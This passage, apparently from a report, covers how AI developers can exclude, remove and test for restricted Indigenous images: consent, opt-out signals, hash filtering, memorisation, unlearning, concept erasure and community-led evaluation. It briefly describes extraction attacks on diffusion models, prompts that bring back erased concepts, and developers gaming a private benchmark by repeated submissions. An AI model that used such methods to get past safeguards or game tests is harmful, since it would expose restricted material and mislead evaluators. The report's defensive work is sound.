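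Another common failure is consulting the community only after collecting the images. The developer has already downloaded the files and asks how to word a notice, while the community is still asking whether the project should happen at all. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that developers should learn how the people concerned see the matter before collecting language data. A subtler failure occurs when the developer alone chooses which images to ask about. Haas and colleagues criticise the NAGPRA process because museum staff, who are typically not Native, make the first decision about what to discuss. Showing the community a plain list of sources, including those the developer thinks harmless, would reduce this problem.

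A file note of "no objections received" usually means the developer has taken silence as agreement. Under the NAGPRA rules, tribes don't have to reply, and an overloaded office may not have opened the letter. Companies can also pass the duty of getting consent to someone else. The Field Museum's NAGPRA director told Holtzman that the museum generally asks researchers to get permission themselves. The AI equivalent would be a data supplier's promise that it has "all necessary consents", with no record of who in the community gave them.

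Whether any community has refused also matters, because a company that approached forty communities and reports forty agreements may have made refusal difficult. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that *IKTRACE* cites, turned down companies' offers to buy its recordings and controls the use of its language data through its own licence. It could refuse effectively because it held the recordings, whereas a community whose photographs are already on other people's websites has to rely on the developer to honour its refusal.

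### Consent and billions of images

Developers can rightly object that these steps are impossible for an entire web-scale dataset. At ten minutes per image, reviewing the 5.85 billion links in LAION-5B would take 975 million hours, and most of the images aren't subject to any community's restrictions. Vidanaarachchi and colleagues hold that open data harvesting violates free, prior and informed consent for Indigenous peoples. If such consent is required for every picture in which an Indigenous person appears, no web-scale dataset could comply.

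The objection is much weaker for sources that a developer already knows to be sensitive, such as ethnographic museums, mission archives and photographers who worked at ceremonies. The developer can leave these out without consulting anyone, and needs consent only for the images it wants to put back. If 2 million links in LAION-5B led to such sources, dropping them all would remove about 0.03% of the dataset's links. How much the developer must consult then depends on how much of this material it wants, so a company that finds 670 hours of review too expensive can ask for fewer images.

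Some restricted pictures will remain under other addresses without anyone's consent, so even a developer that has followed every step here cannot say it has consent for its whole dataset. It can publish which sources it excluded and how anyone else can object. Where the communities that agreed allow it, the developer can also publish who they are and the terms they agreed to.

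## Keeping images out of training and removing them afterwards

A developer needs software to exclude its chosen images from a collection of billions of files. Before training, the software only has to drop entries from a list. Removing images afterwards means changing the model itself, which does not store them as separate files, and the methods for doing this are much less reliable.

### Filters before training

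Dataset makers can combine five kinds of filter, which differ in who has to handle the sensitive pictures.

| Filter | What it needs | What it misses | Who holds sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sources | A list of websites or folders | Reposts, and files on shared delivery networks | Nobody, though the list shows where to look |
| Opt-out signals | A site operator who sets them and a crawler that obeys | Copies on other sites, and anything collected earlier | Nobody beyond the site that already hosts the picture |
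| Caption rules | Names of ceremonies, objects and photographers | Pictures with vague, wrong or missing captions | Whoever keeps the word list, if some of the words are secret |
| Lists of fingerprints (hashes) | A copy of each picture, from which someone computes the hash | Unlisted pictures, and altered copies if the match must be exact | The community or museum; the dataset maker gets only hashes |
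| Trained classifiers | Many labelled examples | Pictures unlike the examples | Whoever trains the classifier |

Blocking sources takes the least effort and should come first. Filtering by caption also takes little effort, but the rules are easy to write badly. A rule that drops every image with "Hopi" in its caption would remove portraits and pictures of pottery and school sports, but keep a photograph from inside a kiva captioned "Arizona, 1897". Rules work better when they look for both a ceremony or type of object and a likely source, such as a mission archive.

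### Opt-out signals

Website operators usually use robots.txt, a public text file, to state which crawlers may visit which folders, but crawlers can ignore it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded visits to 36 websites at their university over 40 days, including visits by 130 bots that declared their identity. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. Bots obeyed less as the rules became stricter, which matters to archives because closing a folder requires one of the strict rules. Some kinds of bots, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

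Some of the apparent violations came from impostors using the name of a compliant bot. Kim and colleagues also cite a smaller study of seven AI bots, in which the six whose developers had promised to respect robots.txt did respect it. The file may therefore work fairly well against large developers that have publicly promised to follow it. But museums that answered Weinberg's survey did not find it effective against swarms of bots.

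A more basic problem for communities is that only someone who controls a website can edit its robots.txt file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a survey of 203 professional artists, 59% of whom had never heard of robots.txt. It also examines more than 1,100 artists' websites, most of which used hosting services that do not let customers change the file. Among the artists who could change it, fewer than 17% had blocked AI crawlers. A source community usually has even less control, because its pictures are on sites belonging to museums, newspapers and tourists.

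A newer signal would reduce the work for operators who want to opt out. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes robots.txt rules that apply to a purpose, such as AI training, instead of naming each crawler. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support in October 2026. Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) reports that all four have committed to deploying it by 2027, which could make it the usual method even though it has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary.

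The proposal takes its definition of training from an IETF draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, which defines it as using a file to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. This covers training an image generator and probably a model that writes descriptions. It does not cover training an ordinary classifier or putting a picture in a test set.

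The signal also doesn't cover what a finished model does with a web page. A chatbot could comply with the signal and still fetch a restricted photograph and describe it to a user. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a separate signal, from the internet company Cloudflare, that lets website operators state different preferences for search, AI input and AI training. A museum that wants to prevent both uses would need to refuse AI input as well as AI training.

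Keller and Thomson state that preferences are "not a security mechanism" and that recipients may choose whether to follow them. According to a summary from the IETF working group, the group is not building any enforcement, and an earlier attempt to settle the drafts ended without consensus. The vocabulary draft could still help communities, because if several parties state preferences about the same file, the strictest one normally applies. A community could then overrule a museum that allows training, if someone built a way to attach the community's statement to the picture. A robots.txt file can't do this, because it shows only the website's preference.

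Blocking individual folders in robots.txt can reveal where restricted pictures are, because anyone can read the file and a folder may be named after a secret ceremony. Museums should give such folders neutral names and put the most sensitive pictures behind a login, although Weinberg found many reluctant to require logins because they also hinder welcome visitors.

An opt-out can also be stored in the picture file. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, created a "Data Mining" field for photographs with the PLUS Coalition. The field stays with the file unless someone saves a copy without it. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI have promised to use crawlers that respect robots.txt. In July, the European Commission (2026) was still deciding which other opt-out signals they should recognise.

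None of these signals removes images that a crawler collected earlier. LAION-5B, including its re-released version, comes from web crawls that ended in September 2022. A museum that opts out today does not change the dataset's list of image links, although anyone who downloads the images now could first check each site's current preferences.

### The LAION-5B re-release

LAION-5B also provides the best precedent for removing images with the help of outside experts. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

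Two child-protection bodies, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied LAION with 16.2 million hashes of known images and links (LAION, 2024). A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. LAION had already computed hashes for the pictures in its dataset to guard against tampering. It compared these with the supplied hashes, added hashes from Stanford, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any.

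The same division of labour would suit restricted images well, because the dataset maker's staff never see the pictures. Many communities would not contribute to a central list, so it would be more realistic for each community, or a museum it trusts, to keep a separate list.

LAION used MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, which change completely if anything in the file changes, so they would miss a museum photograph that a blogger had cropped or resized. Perceptual fingerprints such as PhotoDNA tolerate small changes but produce some false matches.

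If a list of hashes leaks, someone who already has a photograph can compute its hash and check whether it is on the list. A match would confirm that a community considers the picture secret. LAION suggests mixing sensitive hashes with vast numbers of irrelevant ones before sharing a list. This would also remove a few harmless pictures from datasets, which seems a small loss.

People who had downloaded the old dataset also needed to clean their copies, but LAION could not give them a list of illegal links. It told them to compare the two versions and delete whatever was missing from the new one. This was safe because LAION had also removed tens of millions of other links, so nobody can tell from the comparison which ones caused concern. If a dataset maker removed only 300 ceremonial photographs, everyone with the old version could use the same comparison to get a catalogue of them. Removing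 everything from the same museum sites in one batch would be better.

LAION deleted 399 links to children's pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported, even though it could confirm private information in only some of them. This is a useful precedent for honouring a community's request to remove images without requiring proof.

### The base-rate problem

Very few of LAION's removals came from matching known hashes. LAION also removed images that a classifier rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. This combined filter removed about 65 million entries, roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. Many were presumably pornography, which LAION had other reasons to remove, so not all were mistakes. The difference in scale still shows how many images a classifier may remove when its target is rare.

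Suppose 10,000 images in a dataset of a billion are restricted, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It finds 9,500 restricted images and misses 500. It also flags 4,999,950 unrestricted images, so only about one in 527 flagged images is restricted.

If p is the restricted share of the dataset, s the share of restricted images that the classifier catches and f its false-alarm rate, the proportion of correct flags is

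sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

When restricted images are very rare, catching a larger share of them barely helps. Even a classifier that caught them all, with the same false-alarm rate, would flag about 500 harmless images for each restricted one. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 105,000.

Reducing the pool of images before using the classifier helps much more. The table compares the first case with two others, using invented figures.

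| Method | Images flagged | Restricted images among them | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on all one billion images | 5.01 million | 9,500 | 0.19% |
| The same, but the caption must also match a rule that keeps 80% of correct flags and 1% of false ones | 57,600 | 7,600 | 13% |
| Classifier on 2 million museum images, of which 5,000 are restricted | 14,725 | 4,750 | 32% |

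The caption rule makes the list manageable but raises the number of missed images from 500 to 2,400. Searching only museum images misses the 5,000 restricted ones elsewhere in the dataset.

The importance of false alarms depends on what the developer does with flagged images. If people spent ten minutes reviewing each of the five million, they would need about 835,000 hours. Deleting them all without review would remove only 0.5% of the dataset, but the errors would not fall evenly across it. A classifier trained on ceremonial photographs would probably make most of its mistakes on pictures that look similar, such as festival dances, portraits in traditional dress and art that Indigenous people are selling. The developer could lose most of its ordinary pictures of a small Indigenous people and hardly notice the change in the dataset's size.

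The classifier also needs training examples, so somebody has to collect restricted photographs in one place. A community could do this on its own machines, but should be careful about sharing the classifier, because others could use it to search for such pictures.

### What image generators memorise

Removing pictures from a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Most of the pictures probably have a slight influence on how the model draws many things, but it can store some closely enough to reproduce them.

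In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that these models can reproduce images from their training data. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each. When several outputs for one caption were almost identical, the model had probably memorised an image, so they compared those outputs with the original. From 175 million generated pictures, they confirmed about a hundred memorised training images.

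Carlini and colleagues recovered many more training images from small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, than from text-to-image models. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the CIFAR-10 total as 1,280 and notes that the attack needed a searchable training set and several models trained on different parts of it. An outsider testing a commercial generator would normally have neither. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, credits Carlini and colleagues with extracting more than a thousand examples from text-to-image models, but most of those came from the CIFAR-10 experiments.

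The survey also reports that images duplicated more often were easier to extract, and that removing duplicates reduced memorisation. Famous restricted photographs, such as the Zealy daguerreotypes, may therefore be at greatest risk. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to reproduce such a picture, but normally leaves one copy in the training set.

An image generator can reproduce a picture that appeared only once in its training data. Carlini and colleagues tried to extract 500 unusual images from Google's Imagen and recovered three, each of which had appeared only once. The same approach failed on Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 images. More recently, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reported that these models tend to memorise typical pictures. If that holds for large commercial generators, a photograph of a little-known ceremony would be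 at less risk than a conventional portrait, but the Imagen result is a good reason not to rely on this.

The text used to guide a model contributes about as much to copying as duplication does, according to 2023 research summarised in *Cyclic Denoising*. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes memorisation to the lists of numbers that represent images and text in CLIP, the model Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts. The exact, unusual catalogue title of a museum photograph might therefore be the best prompt for retrieving it, and testing only general phrases such as "a Hopi ceremony" could miss a memorised picture.

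Training without captions makes copying rarer but does not prevent it. *Responsible Diffusion* describes SIDE, a method that recovers training images from models trained this way. It trains a classifier on the model's own output and uses it in place of the missing captions. Some attacks also avoid generating millions of pictures. One from 2023 exploits the fact that some text-to-image models can produce a picture in a single denoising step. A developer who fails to extract a restricted photograph with last year's method therefore has only limited assurance that it can't be extracted.

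### Removing something from a trained model

Withdrawing the model is the simplest remedy. The Stanford researchers recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing generators trained on LAION-5B. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. That stopped new downloads from Runway's page but did not delete existing copies.

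A developer that wants to keep offering a model has four main options.

| Remedy | What it removes | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a cleaned dataset | All influence of the excluded files, if no copies remain | Search the new training data for them, then attempt extraction | Expensive; the old model may stay in circulation |
| Unlearning | Some or most of the influence of chosen files | Compare the model with one trained without them, then attempt extraction | Usually approximate, and the developer may need the files again |
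| Concept erasure | The ability to draw a named thing on request | Count how often it still appears, and check other prompts | Other wording may bring it back, and related things may suffer |
| Output filter | Nothing in the model; it blocks matching pictures | Count the near-copies blocked and the harmless pictures blocked | Users who run the model themselves can switch it off |

Retraining is the only one of these methods that starts from a model that has never processed the excluded images. It is also the most expensive, though a developer already about to train a new version can exclude the images at little extra cost. The developer must not train the new version on pictures or captions generated by the old one, because these could carry over the restricted material.

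Unlearning is meant to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. In one common approach, the developer trains it to do worse on the chosen images while keeping its performance on others. This involves running the chosen images through the model, so a developer that has already deleted restricted photographs may have to ask for them again, and a community could reasonably refuse.

Concept erasure usually starts from words. The developer chooses a target such as "Van Gogh style" and changes the model so that the phrase produces something else. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) describes a typical test. The researchers generated 200 images each for the erased target and for other concepts, some closely related to it. For nudity, they also used 4,703 prompts that might lead to it without naming it. A test for a restricted ceremony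 would need indirect prompts too, since a user who doesn't know the ceremony's name might describe the place and the clothing instead.

Erasure can look very successful if researchers report only how often the target disappears. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares several methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion, using both an erasure rate, which is higher when the target appears less often, and a CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match ordinary prompts. A large drop in the CLIP score means that the model has become worse at depicting other things.

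| Model and method | Mean erasure rate | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 14.17% | 25.75 |
| With CeFlune, the paper's own method | 96.83% | 24.57 |
| With STEREO | 96.33% | 24.74 |
| With SAeUron | 100% | 14.07 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unchanged | 31.42% | 25.37 |
| With CeFlune | 96.83% | 24.83 |
| With SalUn | 92.75% | 25.82 |
| With ConceptPrune | 97.75% | 15.16 |

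SAeUron and ConceptPrune have the highest erasure rates but seriously damage the model. CeFlune and STEREO do much less damage but leave a failure rate of 3% to 4%. That rate may be tolerable for a painter's style, but for a secret object it could mean more than 30,000 failures in a million requests. These figures also come from tests on concepts, including celebrities and copyrighted characters, so they do not show whether a model has lost a particular photograph.

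Some researchers test erasure by searching for wording that brings the erased concept back. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses such attacks alongside ordinary measures of picture quality, and also checks whether related concepts survive, for example whether a model can still draw a camera after "gun" is erased. A community would need both checks to find out whether a restricted mask can still appear and whether the model can still draw the people's ordinary clothes.

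A company that runs its own image service can protect restricted images most quickly with an output filter. The filter can compare each new picture with image fingerprints supplied by the community and block close matches while the company prepares a retrained model. This limits further display of the images but does not undo the copying or the training.

### One image or a whole culture

Removing a photograph from a dataset is different from removing a people's name or appearance. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 pictures of a people, 300 of them restricted. If those 300 are removed, a model can still learn about the people's faces, houses, clothes and public art from the other 1,700. Removing every picture whose caption names the people could delete nearly all 2,000, but it would miss restricted pictures whose captions omit the name.

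Erasing a concept after training can remove too little or too much. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a model could still draw a "red car" after researchers erased "car", and that erasing "red car" affected pictures of a "red bus". By analogy, a model might still draw a restricted ceremony when prompted with the ceremony's name after a people's name is erased, and erasing the ceremony might spoil pictures of a neighbouring people's public dances. The researchers also found that erasing narrower concepts one at a time removed a broad concept more effectively than erasing them all at once. For ceremonies, this would require a detailed list of names, which some communities could not give to a developer.

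Developers should therefore choose a method that suits the restriction. If a community objects to particular photographs, the developer should exclude those files and use fingerprints to block copies. Concept erasure makes more sense when the rule forbids any depiction of a certain object or ceremony, including newly generated images. Removing a model's ability to depict a whole people is justified only if that people asks for it.

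### The cost of leaving images out

Excluding too many images can leave a model with little authentic material, so it fills the gap with stereotypes or features borrowed from other peoples. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues that countries with restrictive rules on data mining give up the chance to develop models that understand their own cultures. This is a policy argument, not a measurement, and Meta, which trains such models, funded the research. The argument also concerns national copyright rules, so it applies only loosely to a few thousand ceremonial photographs.

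The concern is still reasonable for everyday material. If developers respond to every possible complaint by dropping Indigenous pictures, their models will learn about Indigenous people mostly from tourist souvenirs, films and uncaptioned photographs. The AI-generated pictures of Maasai ornaments in Kenya may have been an example. Developers can avoid much of the problem by excluding only the restricted images and paying for new, accurately captioned ones that the community is happy to share.

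Biga also notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so creators can be protected after training as well. This helps a painter whose work a generator copies, but it does little for a community whose restricted photograph has no copyright, particularly if the community objects to the copying and viewing that happen before the model produces anything.

An image generator that was never trained on pictures of a ceremony will usually still invent one when asked. Some communities may prefer this to an accurate picture, because a false one reveals nothing that members should learn only at initiation. Others may find an invented ritual insulting, or worry that their own children will believe it. The developer should ask which the community prefers. If the community wants neither, the developer can set the service to decline such requests and offer a picture of something the community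 has approved.

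## Testing models without exposing restricted images

A developer that has left restricted images out of training, or tried to remove their influence afterwards, still has to check whether the model can recognise, describe or generate what they show. The obvious test, showing the images to the model or comparing its output with them, requires someone to collect the images in one place. A public benchmark of secret objects would also give anyone who opened it pictures of those objects, with labels identifying them.

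Evaluators can avoid much of this exposure because only one of the five failures in the table below, reproduction, has to be checked against a restricted image.

### What a test can measure

| Failure | Example | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A generator outputs a near-copy of a photograph taken inside a kiva | The photograph, or a fingerprint computed from it |
| Imitation | A generator puts a clan's restricted design on a T-shirt | A reviewer who knows the design and may look at it |
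| Disclosure | A model explains the part of a public painting's meaning that only initiates should know | The painting, and a reviewer who already knows the meaning |
| False attribution | A model credits one people's dress or art to another | Permitted pictures of known origin |
| Excessive refusal | A model won't describe a school football team because the caption says "Hopi" | Permitted pictures and ordinary requests |

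Tests can also leak secrets through their text. A list of prompts that names restricted ceremonies is itself sensitive, and an answer key for the disclosure test would contain the information the community wants to keep unwritten. Instead, a reviewer who already knows the meaning can mark each answer as acceptable or not without recording why.

Evaluators should always run the refusal test alongside the others, because a model could avoid reproducing, imitating or disclosing anything restricted by declining every request that mentions an Indigenous people. Such a model would be useless to a Hopi teacher making a poster for a school race.

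### When the right answer depends on the viewer

Benchmarks rely on agreed answers, but under a community's rules the right answer may depend on who is asking, where and when. Initiated Zuni are allowed to watch scenes of the 1923 film that uninitiated Zuni are not. A model might be allowed to describe a portrait in February but not in March, because a mourning restriction has begun.

A model can rarely verify who is using it. A community's own archive may use a login to confirm that a user belongs to the right family, and could then properly display a picture that a public chatbot should withhold. Anyone using the chatbot can claim to be an elder. A useful test would send the same request from an anonymous user, from one who claims to be authorised, and from one whom the community's system has verified. The first two should get the same answer.

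Each test item should also record the setting it assumes, who in the community decided on the right answer, and when to check that answer again.

The wording of a refusal also matters, because "I can't show this secret men's object" reveals what the object is. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop participant's suggestion that, for small communities that choose to stay out of AI training, a model could say it has no information about the community, or that "we are not allowed to generate anything about this community". The second message reveals only that a rule exists.

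### How cultural benchmarks get their images

Existing cultural benchmarks are of limited help with restricted material because they give higher scores to models that know more about a people's rituals, whether or not outsiders should know about them.

*DRISHTIKON* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of Indian culture with 64,288 items. Each item pairs a picture with a multiple-choice question in one of 15 languages. The 16 themes include religion, and rituals and ceremonies. The team took its facts from sources such as Wikipedia, a travel site, a site about Indian customs and the Times of India, then chose a picture for each question through Google Image Search.

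The benchmark's 61 annotators earned an average of $2.64 to $3.12 an hour, depending on the language. Only two of them covered everything outside the twelve main language groups, including Sikkim and Ladakh. To check facts, clarity and cultural sensitivity, a second annotator reviewed each question and a cultural expert settled hard cases. The ethics statement addresses copyright, pay and stereotypes, but not permission from the communities shown.

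The DRISHTIKON team released links instead of image files to avoid infringing copyright, so each user makes their own copies, as with LAION-5B. Anyone who runs the benchmark on a company's hosted model, as the team did with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, also sends the pictures to that company. There is no evidence that DRISHTIKON contains a restricted picture, and its published example is the Ganga Aarti, a riverside ritual that crowds watch every day in Varanasi. But the procedure has no step at which a community could refuse a picture.

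*IndicVisionBench* (2025), which has about 5,000 pictures and more than 37,000 questions, came closer to asking permission. People who contributed pictures agreed beforehand to their use in a benchmark for vision models and were told to obscure anything that could identify someone. These steps protect contributors and bystanders, but they don't settle whether a person who photographed a ritual had the right to share it. The planned public release would make a mistake hard to reverse.

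A newer benchmark, *VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing for disclosure but counts it as success. It pairs 7,410 images from eight cultural traditions with critiques that experts wrote in Chinese and English, and grades understanding on five levels, from what is visible up to philosophical aesthetics. In a pilot, models struggled more with the upper three levels.

A model improves when it explains more of the meaning of a painting made for exhibition, but with a restricted design, moving up the same five levels may take it from describing shapes to revealing what they mean to initiates. A benchmark like this could include items where the correct response is to describe just what is visible, but only the source community could say which ones.

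### Studies that ask the people depicted

Other researchers have asked people to judge pictures of their own cultures instead of using answer keys. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants discussed what makes a depiction good or bad, then suggested prompts. The researchers turned these suggestions into 120 prompts, ran each one on two of four image generators, and showed participants a selection of the results at a second session.

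Participants found that the generators missed some subjects entirely, fell back on a dominant culture (often that of northern India), or repeated clichés such as dusty, poor streets. What participants noticed depended on their own background. A Dalit academic, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, described in detail how the pictures reduced Dalit life to dirt and hardship, which participants from other castes did not mention. Participants doubted that outsiders could catch such errors. One from Pakistan wondered whether "it's better to just opt out", an option that tests of picture quality do not normally offer.

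Every participant had to speak English, and many were academics, so poorer and rural people probably had little say. The researchers generated the pictures beforehand, partly for safety. For restricted subjects, this would spare participants some unpleasant surprises, but researchers who might have no right to see the pictures would see them first.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) gave participants more control in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. The 37 participants, in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, each wrote prompts about their own culture, judged the resulting pictures alone and then discussed them in a four-hour workshop. The researchers deliberately let participants define a "good" representation. Participants considered much more than accuracy and relied on their own experience to work out what details would mean to people at home.

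The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of a wink. A thick description explains what the wink signals, whereas a thin one only records that an eye closed. The distinction matters for restricted images because a rule may depend on a detail that someone using a checklist of visible features would mistake for decoration.

Kiden and colleagues planned to build a benchmark but dropped the idea after workshop participants, especially experts in cultural studies, warned against a universal test. Instead, researchers from eight countries wrote down what they expected to see, generated 312 pictures with Google's Gemini from fixed prompts, and rated them. Sixteen other people from the same countries then gave their own ratings and joined a discussion.

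The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures, but they often disagreed about which ones were harmful. The Ugandans called 60% of their pictures demeaning, and the Nigerians 3%. The one woman in the Nigerian group objected to a picture that both men accepted. On a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance, average agreement ranged from 0.53 among the Pakistanis to −0.06 among the Nigerians. These groups are too small to represent their countries, but the results suggest that a score can depend heavily on who evaluates the pictures.

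The workshops also produced evidence against blanket refusal. A participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognisable picture of Rohingya culture, and was upset that it was missing.

### How generators depict Indigenous people and art

Early image generators often left out Indigenous people. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that a manual check of Stable Diffusion's pictures of Americans found no Indigenous people.

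Prompts for Indigenous people tend to produce caricatures. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion for people cooking, hiking, working and so on, with 25 pictures per prompt, and used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for comparison. Indigenous Americans and Australians repeatedly appeared in feathered headgear or similar ornaments, and Indigenous Americans wore feathers even when the prompt specified caps. A prompt for Americans in Parliament produced people seated in a chamber, while the same prompt for Indigenous Americans produced a gathering round a fire.

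For whole countries, the researchers measured how little the activity changed the picture. They compared pictures of an Egyptian cooking, for example, with general pictures of an Egyptian, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical. The average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. Papua New Guinea scored highest, at 0.88. For Indigenous Americans and Australians, the researchers relied on their own reading of the pictures. They could spot a feathered headdress in a kitchen, but all of them grew up in India, so they probably could not recognize a design that a particular clan restricts.

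Tests in Australia found similar clichés. For *Generative Imaginaries of Australia*, Leaver and Srdarov (2025) collected about 700 pictures from five commercial generators. They describe red dirt, Uluru and a sense of wildness in the depictions of Indigenous Australians. In *'Australiana' images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, they report that Meta's generator drew a brick home with a pool for "an Australian's house" and a grass-roofed hut for "an Aboriginal Australian's house". When they tried the same two requests on ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, they again got a brick house and a hut. These examples use one picture per request, so they don't show how often the generators produce such clichés.

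The researchers chose not to publish the pictures of "typical Aboriginal Australian families", because these repeated racist stereotypes and might draw on images of dead people that rightfully belong to First Nations. Nobody has shown that they drew on such images. Readers can still follow the study's finding without seeing the pictures.

*Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* (Hellmann, 2025) describes a New Zealand test of OpenAI's Sora. The prompt "a Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia studio portrait of a man in a cloak, much like those European photographers staged at the time. Repeating a prompt gave nearly the same picture. Hellmann thinks Sora highly likely learned partly from digitised archives and museum collections. A reproduction test against those collections could show whether such a portrait imitates the genre or copies a photograph of somebody's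 ancestor.

Image generators also mix the cultures of different peoples. *How AI images are 'flattening' Indigenous cultures* (McMullan and Stasiuk, 2025) reports that one generator put an elderly First Nations Australian man in a Papuan headdress, and that some figures in AI-made pictures on Adobe Stock had meaningless body markings. These are individual observations, without a count of how often such errors occur. The markings are a problem for testers because an outsider can't tell a meaningless pattern from a restricted one, and a community may object to both.

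These studies give good evidence of stereotyping and false attribution. They examined default depictions, so they provide very little evidence of how often generators reproduce restricted images or imitate restricted designs.

### Safer ways to run a test

*'We can see a savage'* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risks of an ordinary test. The researchers uploaded 100 photographs of "human zoos" to Midjourney and collected 3,839 captions. These zoos were exhibitions that put colonised people on public show. The researchers found cultural erasure, which includes naming the wrong people, in 54.5% of captions and dehumanising language in 11.1%.

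These results are valuable, but the team had to send every photograph to a company, and the team reprinted several in the article, including pictures of people whom the organisers had kidnapped. The team deliberately chose photographs already common online, so it probably added little to their circulation. The same method would expose an obscure archive photograph much more. Midjourney's filters also rejected 34 of the 134 pictures the team tried, and the team left these out, so its percentages describe only pictures the filters accepted.

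The table compares five designs that would expose less.

| Design | Best use | Who sees restricted material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted stand-ins | False attribution, excessive refusal | Nobody, unless the model produces some | The model may treat restricted items differently |
| Invented stand-ins | Whether a model follows a rule it has been given | Nobody | No evidence about real images in the training data |
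| Tests on a community's own machines | Reproduction, imitation | People the community chooses | Needs equipment, staff and usually the model's weights |
| Private images with only scores released | Comparing models or versions | Whoever holds the images | Outsiders can't check the score |
| Review by authorised members | Imitation, disclosure | The reviewers | Slow and sometimes distressing; reviewers may disagree |

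Permitted stand-ins for restricted images are pictures that a community is happy to share, such as those of pottery, public art and sports days. For invented stand-ins, an artist makes up a people, an object and a rule, for example that only women may see the object and only in winter. The evaluator gives the model the rule and the picture, then asks for a description while posing as different users. Anyone can publish and repeat this test. People from real communities should check the drawings first, because an invented design may resemble a real one by accident, especially if an image generator drew it. A model that passes the test could still have memorised a real restricted photograph.

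Tests on a community's own machines work best when the developer supplies the model's weights. Members can then run the prompts on a computer with no internet connection, compare the output with their photographs and delete the output. If the developer won't release an image generator's weights, it can send the community a batch of generated pictures to compare at home. The photographs stay with the community, but the developer learns the prompts, so the prompts should contain only words that are already public. A model that describes images has to receive the pictures themselves, so if it runs only on the developer's servers, the community can test it safely only with stand-in images.

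When a trusted body keeps the images private and releases only scores, it should limit how often a developer can submit a model. A developer that could submit a hundred slightly different versions might learn to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem. The body should also report only totals, because results for each image could reveal what the test contains.

Authorised reviewers have to look at whatever the model produces, including insulting material it makes up. They need pay, the freedom to stop and, where the rules require it, separate panels for men's and women's material. Starting with stand-in images makes sense because developers can rework a model that fails on them before anyone opens a restricted file.

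### Reading a score of 3%

Suppose authorised reviewers look at a generator's output for 600 prompts and decide that 18 of the pictures break the community's rules. The failure rate is 18/600, or 3%. Wilson's method, which suits small percentages, puts the 95% confidence interval at

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.03, n is 600 and z is 1.96. This comes to about 1.9% to 4.7%. If the next version of the model fails on only 10 prompts, the developer can't yet say that it has improved, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

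The calculation treats the 600 prompts as independent, but they may not be. Suppose they consist of 20 wordings for each of 30 subjects, and all 18 failures are among the 20 prompts about one ceremony. Counted by subject, the model failed on one of 30, and the interval widens to about 0.6% to 17%.

As in a dataset audit, the interval doesn't account for failures that reviewers miss. The 3% figure also doesn't predict how often the public will see restricted material, because most users never ask about ceremonies, and someone determined to find a secret object will try many wordings that the test left out. The score can't be used to tell whether the developer trained on a restricted photograph, and it doesn't apply to another community's rules or to the model's next update.

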